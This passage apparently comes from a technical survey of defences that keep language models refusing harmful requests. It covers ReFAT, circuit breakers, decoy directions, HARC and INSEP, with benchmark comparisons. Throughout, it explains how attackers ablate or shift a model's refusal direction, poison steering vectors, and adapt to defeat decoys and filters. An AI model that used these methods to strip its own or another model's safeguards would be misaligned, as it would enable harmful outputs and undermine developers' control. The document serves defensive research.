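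The third row of the table shows that training against perturbations made for each image also protects against universal ones. Mummadi and colleagues explain this by comparing three kinds of average loss, which they call risks. The expected risk is the loss without any attack, the universal risk is the loss under the worst single vector, and the adversarial risk is the loss when the attacker chooses the worst vector for each image separately. They always come in the same order:

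expected risk ≤ universal risk ≤ adversarial risk.

An attacker who can choose a different vector for each image can also use the same vector for all of them, so this attacker is at least as strong as one limited to a single vector. Limiting the adversarial risk therefore also limits the universal risk. But it prepares the network for a stronger attacker than it will face, which lowers the network's accuracy.

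Shared adversarial training lies between standard and universal adversarial training. It splits each batch of images into groups and computes one perturbation per group. With one image per group, this is standard adversarial training. Larger groups bring it closer to the universal case with almost no extra computation. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network misclassified 75% of images once the attacker could change pixel values by 14.9. Training with groups of 64 images raised this threshold to 22.7 without reducing accuracy. Allowing accuracy to drop from 93.25% to 90% raised it to 44.1, about 5 higher than standard adversarial training achieved at the same accuracy.

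Shafahi and colleagues update their perturbation by only one step per batch, and Mummadi and colleagues doubted that it could keep up with a changing network. The network's high accuracy under newly computed attacks suggests that the perturbation did keep up well enough on CIFAR-10.

Another experiment, in semantic segmentation, matters more for refusal. In this task, a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Shared training made the network much more robust to universal perturbations than standard adversarial training did (the attack needed pixel changes of 111.7, compared with 62.5), but less robust to perturbations made for a single image (5.9, compared with 11). The researchers' explanation is that an image-specific perturbation can erase what is in the picture, such as the edges of a window, as well as add misleading patterns. A universal perturbation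 can only add patterns, because it is made without knowing what each image will contain, so training on shared perturbations teaches a network to resist additions but not erasure.

Directional ablation is a form of erasure, since it removes the whole refusal component from each activation, however large that component is. A language model trained to withstand fixed steering vectors might therefore still be vulnerable to ablation.

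### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Yu and colleagues trained on ablation itself. Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), has the same two-player form as universal adversarial training, except that the second player doesn't search for the worst perturbation and simply removes the refusal direction. Training repeats these steps:

1. Every few updates, estimate the difference in means again from new samples of harmful and harmless requests, because the direction changes along with the weights.
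2. Remove the component along this direction while the model processes some of the harmful requests.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses anyway.
4. Train on harmless requests with helpful answers, leaving the activations alone, so that the model stays useful.

Once trained, the model runs normally. The table shows the attack success rate when the researchers ablated the refusal direction. The third column gives the rate after further training on the same refusals without ablation, and the fourth gives it for the best of the other adversarial training methods they tried on each model.

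| Model | No further training | Ordinary refusal training | Best other method | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 44.6% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 64.4% | 18.8% |

After ReFAT, Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests even without an attack, and ablation raised that rate by less than three percentage points. In the other two models, ablation still raised the rate by 14 to 15 points. Text-based attacks also became less effective. For example, an automated search for adversarial suffixes succeeded on 12% to 17% of requests, down from 27% to 64%.

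ReFAT changed the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge by less than one point. To measure over-refusal, Yu and colleagues used 100 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama answered 97.2% of them before ReFAT and 97.6% after, while Gemma went from 89.2% to 88.7% and Mistral from 92.4% to 88.4%. Mistral's rate fell just as far after ordinary refusal training, so ablation during training doesn't seem to be the cause. These figures may somewhat understate over-refusal, because the training data included 150 other prompts from the same collection.

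The method also adds little compute. It needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning and no extra backward passes, whereas methods that search for a perturbation with gradients needed about eleven times as many of each.

ReFAT relies on the refusal direction being a good substitute for the worst perturbation. Yu and colleagues tested this by ranking the direction against 99 random vectors of the same length, according to how far each lowered the refusal margin. In the later layers, the refusal direction ranked near the top. This test is rather easy to pass because, in 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the boundary normal. Any direction with a cosine of 0.1 would normally beat all of them. There could be much more damaging perturbations that ReFAT never trains against.

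The results also depend on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker would estimate a new refusal direction on the defended model, and the paper's main text doesn't specify whether the ablation test did this. In the sample answers, ablation still had some effect on the trained Llama model, which opened cheerfully, as the undefended model did under attack, but then declined. Refusal had evidently become less dependent on the first few words. The defence sometimes failed when an adversarial suffix made the model answer in Italian or slang, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of prompts used to compute their refusal direction.

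### What latent adversarial training does to the direction

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closer to standard adversarial training in vision. For each training example, it uses gradients to find a perturbation of limited length that makes the model misbehave when added to its internal activations. It then trains the model to behave well despite the perturbation. This should also protect against universal perturbations within the same length limit, because the worst perturbation for each example is at least as harmful as any universal one.

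This training did little against ablation. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a Llama 3 8B model trained this way still complied with 45.0% of harmful requests after ablation, compared with 53.3% for the original. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the standard chat version of Llama 2 7B with two versions that had further training, one against perturbations of the vectors that represent the input tokens and one against perturbations of later activations. For each version, they took the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much of the variation lay along the strongest directions. They then ablated each version's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

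| Version of Llama 2 7B | Strongest direction | Second direction | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Trained on perturbed input vectors | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated about three quarters of the variation in two directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. They conclude that the training makes a model more vulnerable to its own refusal direction, but the drop from 20.4% to 16.9% is small enough to be due to chance. The improvement from perturbing the input vectors is much clearer.

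The results fit Labunets' account of why some models resist ablation better than others. Dividing 1 by the strongest direction's share gives an approximate stable rank of 2.0 for the standard model, 2.3 for the version trained on perturbed input vectors, and 1.9 for latent adversarial training. More refusals survived where the stable rank was higher. But three versions of one model are very little evidence, and nobody knows how removing the second direction as well would have changed the results. That seems especially relevant for latent adversarial training, where the second direction carries four times its usual share.

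Abbas and colleagues also tested each model with the other's direction. The model with latent adversarial training resisted the standard model's direction better than its own. A developer who tested it only with the standard model's direction would therefore have overestimated the defence.

The contrast with vision probably has to do with the length of the perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues trained and tested their networks with the same limit on pixel changes. Latent adversarial training also limits the length of its perturbations, but ablation isn't bound by that limit, so the guarantee from the ordering of risks doesn't apply.

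### Training on random perturbations

Gu and colleagues, whose random vectors weakened refusal in a dozen models, used the same vectors in a defence called layer-wise adversarial patch training. They collected 4,862 cases in which a random vector at some layer had changed a safe answer into an unsafe one. For 60% of these cases, they added a random vector at the layer where the model had failed and trained the model to give its original safe answer. This training harmed the model's other abilities, so they averaged the trained weights with the original ones. They gave the trained weights the largest share, up to half, that lowered the model's score on a common-sense test by no more than five points.

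The table shows the attack success rate at the most vulnerable layer for the three chat models, measured on the remaining cases.

| Chat model | Before | After | Share of trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 28% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 13% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 30% | 10% |

Llama 3.1 8B improved least, unsurprisingly, since its final weights were 90% those of the undefended model. Scores on a mathematics test fell by one to four points. Gu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from models refusing more requests of every kind.

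Training at particular layers lowered the attack success rate across the whole model. But each time, a different layer became the most vulnerable, and the researchers warn that the weakness may keep reappearing elsewhere. Experience with fixed perturbations in 2016 suggests the same problem. Random vectors are also about the weakest attack to train against. Shafahi and colleagues found that training on weaker attacks produced less robust networks, and the results here cover only further random vectors, not ablation or vectors fitted to each prompt.

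### Making activations ignore the attack

People who can only type prompts are in much the same position as the attacker in vision, since they control the input and nothing else. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, defended five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, against this kind of attacker. Each training example pairs a plain request with a rewritten version meant to get around the model's refusal. The two prompts end in the same few formatting tokens, which mark the point where the model's turn begins. Activation consistency training minimises

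Σ ‖h(rewritten prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model under training, h₀ is the activation in the original model, and the sum runs over all layers and over the shared tokens. The rewritten request should then leave the model in the same state as the plain one, which it already refuses. The method needs no written refusals, and about 100 pairs per model were enough.

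The researchers compared activation consistency training with a method that trains the model to give the same output, including the chain of thought, for both prompts. Both methods worked well against a fixed set of jailbreaks. For a harder test, they trained a separate language model by trial and error to break each defended model. This attacker succeeded almost every time against undefended models, but almost never against three of the five models with activation consistency training. The output-based defence was much less reliable against it.

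They used the same approach against prompt injection, in which text that a model is given to process, such as a web page, contains instructions from an attacker. Against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker succeeded on 37.0% of examples with activation consistency training and 57.4% with the output-based method. On one set of fixed attacks, the output-based method did better (4.4% against 29.6%), so a test without an adaptive attacker would have favoured the weaker defence. Neither method protected Google's small Gemma 4 model against the trained attacker. General knowledge scores fell by a few points.

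Activation consistency training seems to settle the refusal before the chain of thought begins. When Shah and colleagues replaced the reasoning of a model trained this way with reasoning that favoured compliance, the model still tended to refuse, whereas the model with the output-based defence often complied.

The defence is unsuitable on its own for models with open weights. The researchers averaged the difference between the defended and the original model's activations and found that it acted as a single steering direction. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made the model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting enough of it from the defended model's activations made that model comply with most of them. At moderate strength the direction caused hardly any over-refusal, so it is quite specific. Training against varied prompts had produced another refusal direction, which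 anyone with both sets of weights could remove. The tests covered attacks through text, and the researchers say that attackers with access to gradients might still succeed.

### Filters and the people who can switch them off

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and clean its input. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the perturbation rectifying network of Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), a small network placed in front of an image classifier and trained to correct perturbed pictures so that the classifier labels them correctly. A detector examines the difference between the original and corrected pictures. If the difference shows signs of a perturbation, the classifier gets the corrected picture; otherwise it gets the original. Training requires many universal perturbations, which are slow to compute, so the researchers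 generated synthetic ones from a smaller set. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019) instead added units inside the classifier that correct the internal features most affected by universal perturbations.

These defences don't require retraining the classifier, but they work best if the attacker doesn't know about them. Mummadi and colleagues raise this objection to the rectifying network, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that informed attackers have easily defeated similar filters designed to stop image-specific perturbations.

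When a language model's weights are public, whoever runs the model can skip the filter. If the repair happens inside the model, they can change the activations after it. So filtering is useful only to a defender who runs the model, such as a company that hosts it.

A hosting company that accepts steering vectors from customers can inspect the perturbation on its own before any prompt arrives. A defender in vision lacks this advantage, because an image filter receives only the sum of the picture and the perturbation and has to separate them.

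*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* tests such a check on poisoned vectors. These seem to serve a harmless purpose, such as making a model answer in Spanish or in lower case, but somebody has altered the example texts used to create them so that the vectors also suppress refusal. Across eight combinations of model and purpose, the poisoned vectors had attack success rates of 20% to 55%. Clean vectors for the same purposes stayed below 11% in all but one case.

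Reading the texts was almost useless as a defence. A strong language model acting as a safety auditor flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned texts. The geometry was much more revealing. Clean vectors were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of at most 0.10 in size, while the poisoned ones had cosines of 0.22 to 0.59 with its reverse. To clean a vector v, the defender estimates the refusal direction r of the hosted model, scaled to length 1, and uses

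v − (v·r)r

instead. This is the same formula as directional ablation, but applied once to the vector and not to the model's activations. On average it removed 82% of the increase in attack success that poisoning had caused. The vectors still did their advertised job about as well as before, with changes of at most nine points, and clean vectors were almost unaffected.

Li and colleagues found much less benefit in removing the refusal component from ordinary steering vectors, which can also weaken refusal through other directions. The poisoner had deliberately turned the vector towards the opposite of the refusal direction, so removing that component removed most of the attack's effect.

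A poisoner who knew about the defence could aim for those other directions. The study includes a partial test of this, in which the poisoner had to keep the vector's cosine with the reversed refusal direction below a limit. With a limit of 0.10, the attack kept only 3% of its effect. But the poisoner was still trying to get as close as possible to that one direction, and the test covered one combination of model and purpose. It shows that the attack fails when a defender blocks the only direction it aims for, but not what would happen if the poisoner optimised for harmful answers directly. A provider might do better with a direction learned for the task, as Li and Kasneci did, or by testing each vector on harmful requests before accepting it.

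### What a guarantee would promise

Every robustness figure so far comes from testing particular attacks. Mummadi and colleagues report that an attacker needs pixel changes of 44.1, but this is the smallest successful change their search found, so they describe such figures as upper bounds on the network's true robustness. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation shorter than some distance R can change the decision.

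One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how fast the model's score can change. Suppose the refusal margin F is 6 for some prompt, and a proof shows that F can't change by more than K = 2 per unit of distance. Then no perturbation shorter than

R = F/K = 3

can bring the margin to zero. The certificate holds for every direction, including directions that nobody has thought of. If 90% of harmful prompts have a certified distance of at least 3, no universal perturbation shorter than 3 can break refusal on more than 10% of them.

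A certificate designed for universal perturbations could give a stronger guarantee than certificates for single prompts. Suppose every refused prompt lies at distance 1 from a flat boundary, but half must move left to cross it and half must move right. Certificates for single prompts cover perturbations only up to length 1. But no single vector, however long, can push both groups across, so at least half the refusals will always remain.

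This reasoning also applies to language models, but small values of K are hard to prove for deep models. If all one can prove is that each of 30 layers stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.5, the limit for the whole stack is 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000. A certified distance based on that number would be too small to be useful.

### Why a limit on length misses ablation

Ablation moves each activation by its whole component along the refusal direction, however large that is. A certificate with distance R therefore covers ablation only for prompts whose component is no larger than R, and only if the attacker ablates at a single place in the model.

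Certifying larger distances would cause over-refusal. Suppose the difference in means has length 5. If the model had to refuse everywhere within 5 of the average harmful activation, it would also have to refuse at the average harmless one. Individual prompts also differ in other directions, which leaves some room to certify larger distances without over-refusal. But if only the perturbation's length is limited, the model must be robust in every direction, including those that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This conflict rarely arises in vision, because the limit is small enough that a perturbed picture still shows the same thing.

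A guarantee suited to ablation would have to hold for movement of any distance along a few directions and little or no movement along the others. The flat model shows how demanding that is. Let the refusal margin be F(h) = w·h + b, and let the attacker ablate the direction of w. Every prompt then has a margin of b. The model keeps refusing harmful requests only if b is positive, so it must refuse by default and answer only when an activation contains evidence that the request is harmless.

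Even such a model fails if the attacker uses the method of Marshall and colleagues to set the component along w to its harmless average. Every harmful prompt then has the same margin as a typical harmless prompt, and the model answers it. This happens for any choice of w and b, so a refusal that depends on a single flat boundary can't be guaranteed to withstand this kind of edit, however far the harmful prompts lie from the boundary.

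## Can refusal be made to survive the removal of a direction?

An attacker who holds the weights can defeat any refusal that depends on a single flat boundary, so a defence has to make refusal depend on more than one direction or make the important direction hard to find. Varying the opening words of refusals during training is one attempt to spread refusal across several directions. Other methods change the model's geometry more directly, and some are designed to make the attacker's estimate of the direction inaccurate.

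### The proposal from vision

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ended their 2017 analysis by suggesting that robust classifiers could be built by suppressing the subspace of directions along which the decision boundary bends around many images at once. They thought regularisation, a penalty added to the training loss, might do this, but left the experiments for later.

Vision researchers later developed two kinds of penalty that act on all directions, not only the shared ones. Jacobian regularisation penalises the gradient of the classifier's scores. If the boundary is flat, halving the gradient while keeping the margin the same doubles an input's distance from the boundary. Curvature regularisation penalises how much the gradient changes over a small step, which tends to flatten the boundary and lengthen any sideways path across it.

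Neither penalty carries over easily to refusal. Pixel values have a fixed scale, but training can rescale a language model's activations. Suppose training doubles every activation at some layer and halves the weights that multiply them. This halves the gradient and doubles the distance to the boundary, so the Jacobian penalty falls. But the component along the refusal direction also doubles, and ablation removes all of it, so the attack works exactly as well as before.

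Flattening the refusal boundary doesn't help if refused prompts share a normal, because a shared normal is the easiest case for the attacker. Flattening would help if refusal boundaries bent along shared directions, but researchers haven't established that they do.

### Moving harmful requests elsewhere

Zou and colleagues introduced representation rerouting, better known as circuit breakers, in 2024. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes the rerouting loss as having two parts. One pushes the activations for harmful prompts towards a random target or one perpendicular to the original activations, and the other keeps the activations for harmless prompts in place. If this works, ablating a refusal direction from a displaced activation won't restore the state from which the model could have written a harmful answer.

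In Llama 3 8B, ablation made the undefended model comply with 85.1% of harmful requests and the rerouted model with only 1.1%. Results were much less consistent when Muhamed and colleagues trained rerouted versions of five more models. Ablation succeeded on 0% of requests in Yi 1.5 9B, 6.5% in GLM-4 9B, 35.2% in Mistral 7B, 65.0% in Gemma 2 9B (compared with 66.5% without any defence) and 77.6% in Qwen3 8B.

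The 1.1% figure overstates the method's robustness, because some attacks probably failed when ablation left the model unable to write properly. Ablation lowered the rerouted Llama model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked from 1 to 10, from 7.73 to 5.40. When the attacker also removed a second direction, the score recovered to 7.19. After a third, the model complied with 75% of harmful requests. Rerouting had kept a single ablation from eliciting the harmful answers, but the model could still produce them.

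### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in the models they studied. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that successful text-based attacks exploit this separation. One attack suppressed only the refusal signal, another suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and a third suppressed both. The harmfulness signal often returned while the model was writing its harmful answer, but too late for the model to switch to refusing.

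HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) trains the two signals to appear together. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosines between a harmful prompt's activations and the two directions. The method minimises

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

which reaches zero once both cosines are at least m. If m were 0.3 and the cosines were 0.4 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.2, all of it due to the weak refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive cosine. The same terms apply to activations from the answer itself, so that a harmfulness signal that appears late can still lead to a refusal. Two further terms train explicit refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

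The formula is a sum, so it rewards each signal separately and doesn't link them. Chua and colleagues say the coupling develops indirectly over many training steps, as they keep re-estimating the directions. By the end of training, the two directions had become more alike in the trained layers and those after them.

HARC cut the average success rate of four text-based attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B. On one test, over-refusal also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. Because HARC amplifies an existing signal, it was least effective against an attack whose prompts barely activate either direction. That attack still succeeded on 29% of requests in Llama and 34% in Qwen.

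Chua and colleagues designed HARC to defend against attackers who can only type prompts, and they did not test it against ablation. It might make ablation easier, because the more closely the harmfulness and refusal directions align, the more of one signal an attacker removes by ablating the other. They did test it against retraining, and about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo the defence. They attribute this to HARC changing only a small subspace, because such a change does little damage to the model's other abilities but is also easier to reverse.

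### Planting a decoy

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) leaves the refusal mechanism alone and corrupts the attacker's estimate of it. Muhamed and colleagues take over a few units that have little influence on the model's output. Each unit reads the component a of an activation along the refusal direction and adds

s · β · a² · σ(βa) · u

to the residual stream. Here u is a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal, s and β are positive numbers that set the strength, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. With s = β = 1, a component of 5 adds 24.8 along u, a component of 1 adds 0.7, and a component of −5 adds 0.2. Harmful prompts thus get a large push along u and harmless ones hardly any, so the difference in means points mostly along u. An attacker who ablates it removes mainly the decoy.

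Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on the overlap between the attacker's direction and the refusal direction, which for single directions is the size of the cosine between them. Let A be the length of the decoy's contribution to the difference in means, ρ the length of everything else in it, and ρ_R the length of the part of ρ that lies along refusal. If A is greater than ρ, then

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (A − ρ).

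The proof is short for a single direction. The decoy is perpendicular to the refusal direction, so the difference in means has a refusal component of at most ρ_R. Its total length is at least A − ρ, because the other parts can cancel at most ρ of the decoy. The cosine of its angle with the refusal direction is therefore at most ρ_R/(A − ρ). With A = 50, ρ = 8 and ρ_R = 5, this limit is 5/42, or about 0.12, so the attacker's direction is at least 83° from the refusal direction.

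Against an attacker who removes k directions, A becomes the strength of the k-th strongest decoy signal. If the total squared strength is fixed, k equal signals are each weaker than a single signal by a factor of √k. In this example, four signals would each have a strength of 25, giving a limit of 0.29. With 16 signals, the formula gives a value above 1, so it sets no limit.

In experiments, going from one decoy per layer to four raised the success rate of single-direction ablation from 10% to 27% and lowered that of 16-direction ablation from 5% to 2%, which shows part of this trade-off. But in another experiment in the same paper, 16-direction ablation had a 39% success rate against the simplest kind of decoy, so it is unclear how well DDO withstands attacks that remove more directions.

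### What the overlap bound leaves out

A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives, because how much ablation removes depends on the activation as well as the angle. Suppose an activation has two components, the first for refusal and the second for the decoy, and the average is (0, 0) for harmless prompts and (5, 50) for harmful ones. The difference in means has a cosine of only 0.10 with the refusal axis, but ablating it takes the average harmful activation to (0, 0), which removes the refusal component entirely. The same happens with any decoy, because ablating the exact difference in means always removes the whole gap between the two averages at that point in the model.

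The decoy does protect an activation that no longer contains it. Ablating the same direction from (5, 0) gives (4.95, −0.50), which keeps nearly all of the refusal component. This may happen in practice, because the attack ablates throughout the model. The earliest ablations could remove most of the decoy, while the later ones still use directions estimated when the decoy was present.

Muhamed and colleagues state as a modelling assumption that a small overlap leads to few harmful answers. Their experiments suggest that geometry alone isn't enough, since attack success was still 72.3% with random decoy directions perpendicular to the refusal direction. The final method optimises the decoys against a simulated attack, rewarding those for which ablation leaves the model's output unchanged.

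With that optimisation, attack success under standard ablation fell from 85.1% to 1.8% in Llama 3 8B. It was between 0% and 8% in the five other models of the main comparison. Llama fully answered 91.6% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, down from 94.8%. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, because the method adjusts only the decoys and freezes the original weights.

### An attacker who tries again

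Muhamed and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who estimates a new direction after each removal, for up to eight rounds. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, including representation bending (RepBend), a method related to rerouting that reshapes harmful activations with additional penalties. The attacker may stop at any round, so safety depends on the worst round.

| Defence | Attack success, first round | Attack success, worst round | MT-Bench before attack | MT-Bench, first round | MT-Bench, worst round |
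|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 7.89 | 7.47 | 7.47 |
| RepBend | 4% | 58% | 7.69 | 4.00 | 6.62 |
| ReFAT | 3% | 60% | 7.37 | 2.46 | 3.46 |
| DDO | 0% | 65% | 7.67 | 7.96 | 6.17 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 75% | 7.73 | 5.40 | 7.11 |

The 65% for DDO isn't directly comparable with the 1.8% under standard ablation. The 65% is one judging model's result for a version with eight groups of decoys, while the 1.8% is an average across three judges for the version with one decoy per layer. The right comparison is with the undefended model's 73% in the same test. Against that baseline, even the best trained defence lowered the attacker's success by only 15 percentage points, and DDO lowered it by 8. A second version of DDO with different settings did no better than circuit breakers, at 75%.

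The defences did leave the attacker with a less useful model. When each was most compliant, the undefended model scored 7.47 on MT-Bench and the DDO model scored 6.17. The altered DDO model still writes coherent answers, however.

DDO also assumes that the attacker has no copy of the original model. Muhamed and colleagues recommend it to hosting platforms, among others, as a way to harden models before redistributing them. But the undefended original is often already public, and an attacker could use that instead. The assumption is more realistic for a developer who adds the decoys before the first release.

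### Making harmful and harmless prompts look alike

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the information from the difference in means. Let p be a prompt's component along it. They measure how well p separates the two groups of prompts by the ratio

d = (mean of p for harmful prompts − mean of p for harmless prompts)² / (variance of p for harmful prompts + variance of p for harmless prompts).

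If the means are 9 and 4 and both variances are 1, d is (9 − 4)²/(1 + 1), or 12.5. If training moves the means to 6 and 5.5 and raises both variances to 2, d falls to (6 − 5.5)²/(2 + 2), or about 0.06. Training can't lower d by rescaling all the activations, as it could with a Jacobian penalty. The method recomputes the direction at every step and concentrates on the prompts currently easiest to separate.

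A model that treated all prompts alike would have a very low d and would be useless. INSEP therefore minimises

λ_d · d/d₀ + λ_r · R + λ_c · C + λ_p · P,

where d₀ is the ratio before training and the λ's are weights. R is the average −log probability of the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, and C is the same quantity for its answers to harmless ones. P is like R, except that the reply already begins with a few agreeable words, after which the model must still refuse. The method leaves out prompts that the original model handled wrongly, so it doesn't train those errors in.

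In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the harmful prompt originally had the larger component along the difference in means 99.7% of the time in Llama 3.2 1B. After INSEP training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. Another linear classifier, which accounts for how the activations vary, still ranked 99.9% of pairs correctly. The activations therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, although the difference in means no longer separated them.

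This would be a serious weakness if the attacker could ablate the classifier's direction instead. Brugere and colleagues tried that, and the defended model's harm score was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the undefended model, the same attack produced a score of 0.395, lower than the 0.540 from ablating the difference in means, even though the classifier separated the prompts at least as well. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may therefore have little effect on refusal. The defended model's refusals must depend on some other structure, but the experiments don't identify it.

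### Why harm scores reward broken models

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Four attacks change the weights, using a set of harmful and harmless prompts to decide what to remove. The fifth leaves them unchanged and supplies the first words of the reply. The attacker makes all estimates on the defended model. In most of the weight attacks, the attacker also keeps the version that best suppresses refusal with little damage to ordinary answers.

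A low harm score by itself is misleading here, because gibberish and evasive replies count as safe. Latent adversarial training gave Llama 3.2 1B a near-perfect harm score of about 0.003, but the model refused 87% of harmless test prompts even without an attack. AMRA, which replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes, lowered Gemma 2 2B's score to 0.007, but that model replied directly to only 17% of requests.

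The composite score therefore multiplies three quantities:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, K/K₀).

Coherence is the share of well-formed replies, directness is the share that address the request, and K/K₀ is the defended model's score on a general knowledge test divided by the undefended model's. Taking the minimum prevents a low over-refusal rate from offsetting incoherence. For the AMRA version of Gemma, the composite is 0.993 × 0.17 × 0.49, or 0.08.

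The table gives averages over the eight models. The third column uses the most harmful of the five attacks instead of their mean. ART trains models to keep refusing after ablation, and Booster was designed to resist harmful retraining.

| Defence | Composite, mean harm | Composite, worst attack | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
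| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |

INSEP has a dedicated training term for the attack that supplies the opening words, but it still leads by a wide margin when that attack is excluded, with a mean composite of 0.789 against 0.540 for the next best method. In a separate experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the separability term lowered the composite from 0.878 to 0.705. Removing the term that preserves answers to harmless prompts lowered it to 0.486, because the model became incoherent and refused too often.

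INSEP's lead over the other defences depends partly on how the methods are tuned. The main comparison used each method's default settings, and Brugere and colleagues had to rewrite three of the methods from their published descriptions. When they searched 100 configurations of five of the defences on Qwen 2.5 7B, the composite score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for circuit breakers and from 0.416 to 0.743 for AMRA. The best INSEP configuration still led with 0.949, but by a smaller margin.

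INSEP was weakest in Mistral 7B, where harm scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 across the five attacks. In Phi-4, it raised over-refusal from about 10% to 22%. The defence also depends on where in the prompt the attacker can read activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, access to other points raised the worst-case harm to 0.328, and training INSEP at more points lowered it to 0.133.

### Why ReFAT does well in one comparison and badly in another

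ReFAT trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, only 4.4% of standard ablation attacks succeeded against it. But in Brugere and colleagues' comparison, ReFAT had a higher mean harm score than no defence.

Part of the explanation is that the models differ. Brugere and colleagues did not test Llama 3 8B, the model on which ReFAT looks best. When Muhamed and colleagues trained ReFAT versions of other models, ablation succeeded on 0% of requests in Yi 1.5 9B but 52.9% in GLM-4 9B and 57.6% in Mistral 7B. Brugere and colleagues reported an average harm score of 0.588 for their own Mistral 7B version under a similar attack. The two studies broadly agree on this model, although one measures a success rate and the other an average score.

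The versions of ReFAT differ too. For Llama, Muhamed and colleagues used published weights, which fully answered only 60.4% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The model's frequent refusals help it in a test of harmful requests. For the other models, they tried several settings and kept the one that best resisted ablation. Brugere and colleagues used the default settings, and their versions refused at most 7% of harmless prompts but gave little protection. Poor settings don't fully explain the weak protection, though, because their search for better settings on Qwen 2.5 7B raised ReFAT's composite only from 0.291 to 0.398.

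The choice of attack probably matters most. Muhamed and colleagues' standard ablation removes a direction at every layer, regardless of how much this damages the model, and it cut the ReFAT model's MT-Bench score from 7.37 to 2.46. A model this damaged gives few harmful answers because it gives few good answers of any kind. Brugere and colleagues' attackers avoid such damage where they can.

Muhamed and colleagues also ran an automated search over possible changes to the weights and reported the most successful attack. It broke 85.3% of refusals in the same ReFAT version of Llama, compared with 88.7% in the undefended model and 18.0% with DDO. So ReFAT also does badly in their comparison when the attacker can choose among attacks.

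The measures obscure different failures. A success rate of 4.4% does not reflect the over-refusal or the broken text. Both would lower the composite, but ReFAT's composite is low for a different reason. Brugere and colleagues' versions wrote well but mostly complied with the attacker.

RepBend's results vary just as much between studies. The Llama 3 8B version that Muhamed and colleagues tested fully answered 98.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, whereas Chua and colleagues' version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.8% of the prompts in a similar test. A result for one trained version of a defence is therefore weak evidence about the method in general.

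### The lesson of adaptive attacks

Some early defences for image classifiers made the gradients useless to an attacker, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. The networks looked robust because attacks that followed the gradient failed. But the decision boundary was still close to the images, and attackers could cross it by approximating the gradient in another way. Other defences trained artificial weak spots into the network as traps, so that a search for a perturbation would end in a pattern that a detector could recognise. Attackers who knew about the traps learned to search around them.

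DDO is a trap of this kind, with the decoy as the artificial weak spot. It worked very well against an attacker who estimated each direction once, but much less well against one who tried again. Muhamed and colleagues found the same with simpler defences. Rotating the refusal direction by a fixed angle left attack success at 68%, because the attacker only had to estimate the rotated direction. A decoy that grew in proportion to the refusal component left attack success at 92%.

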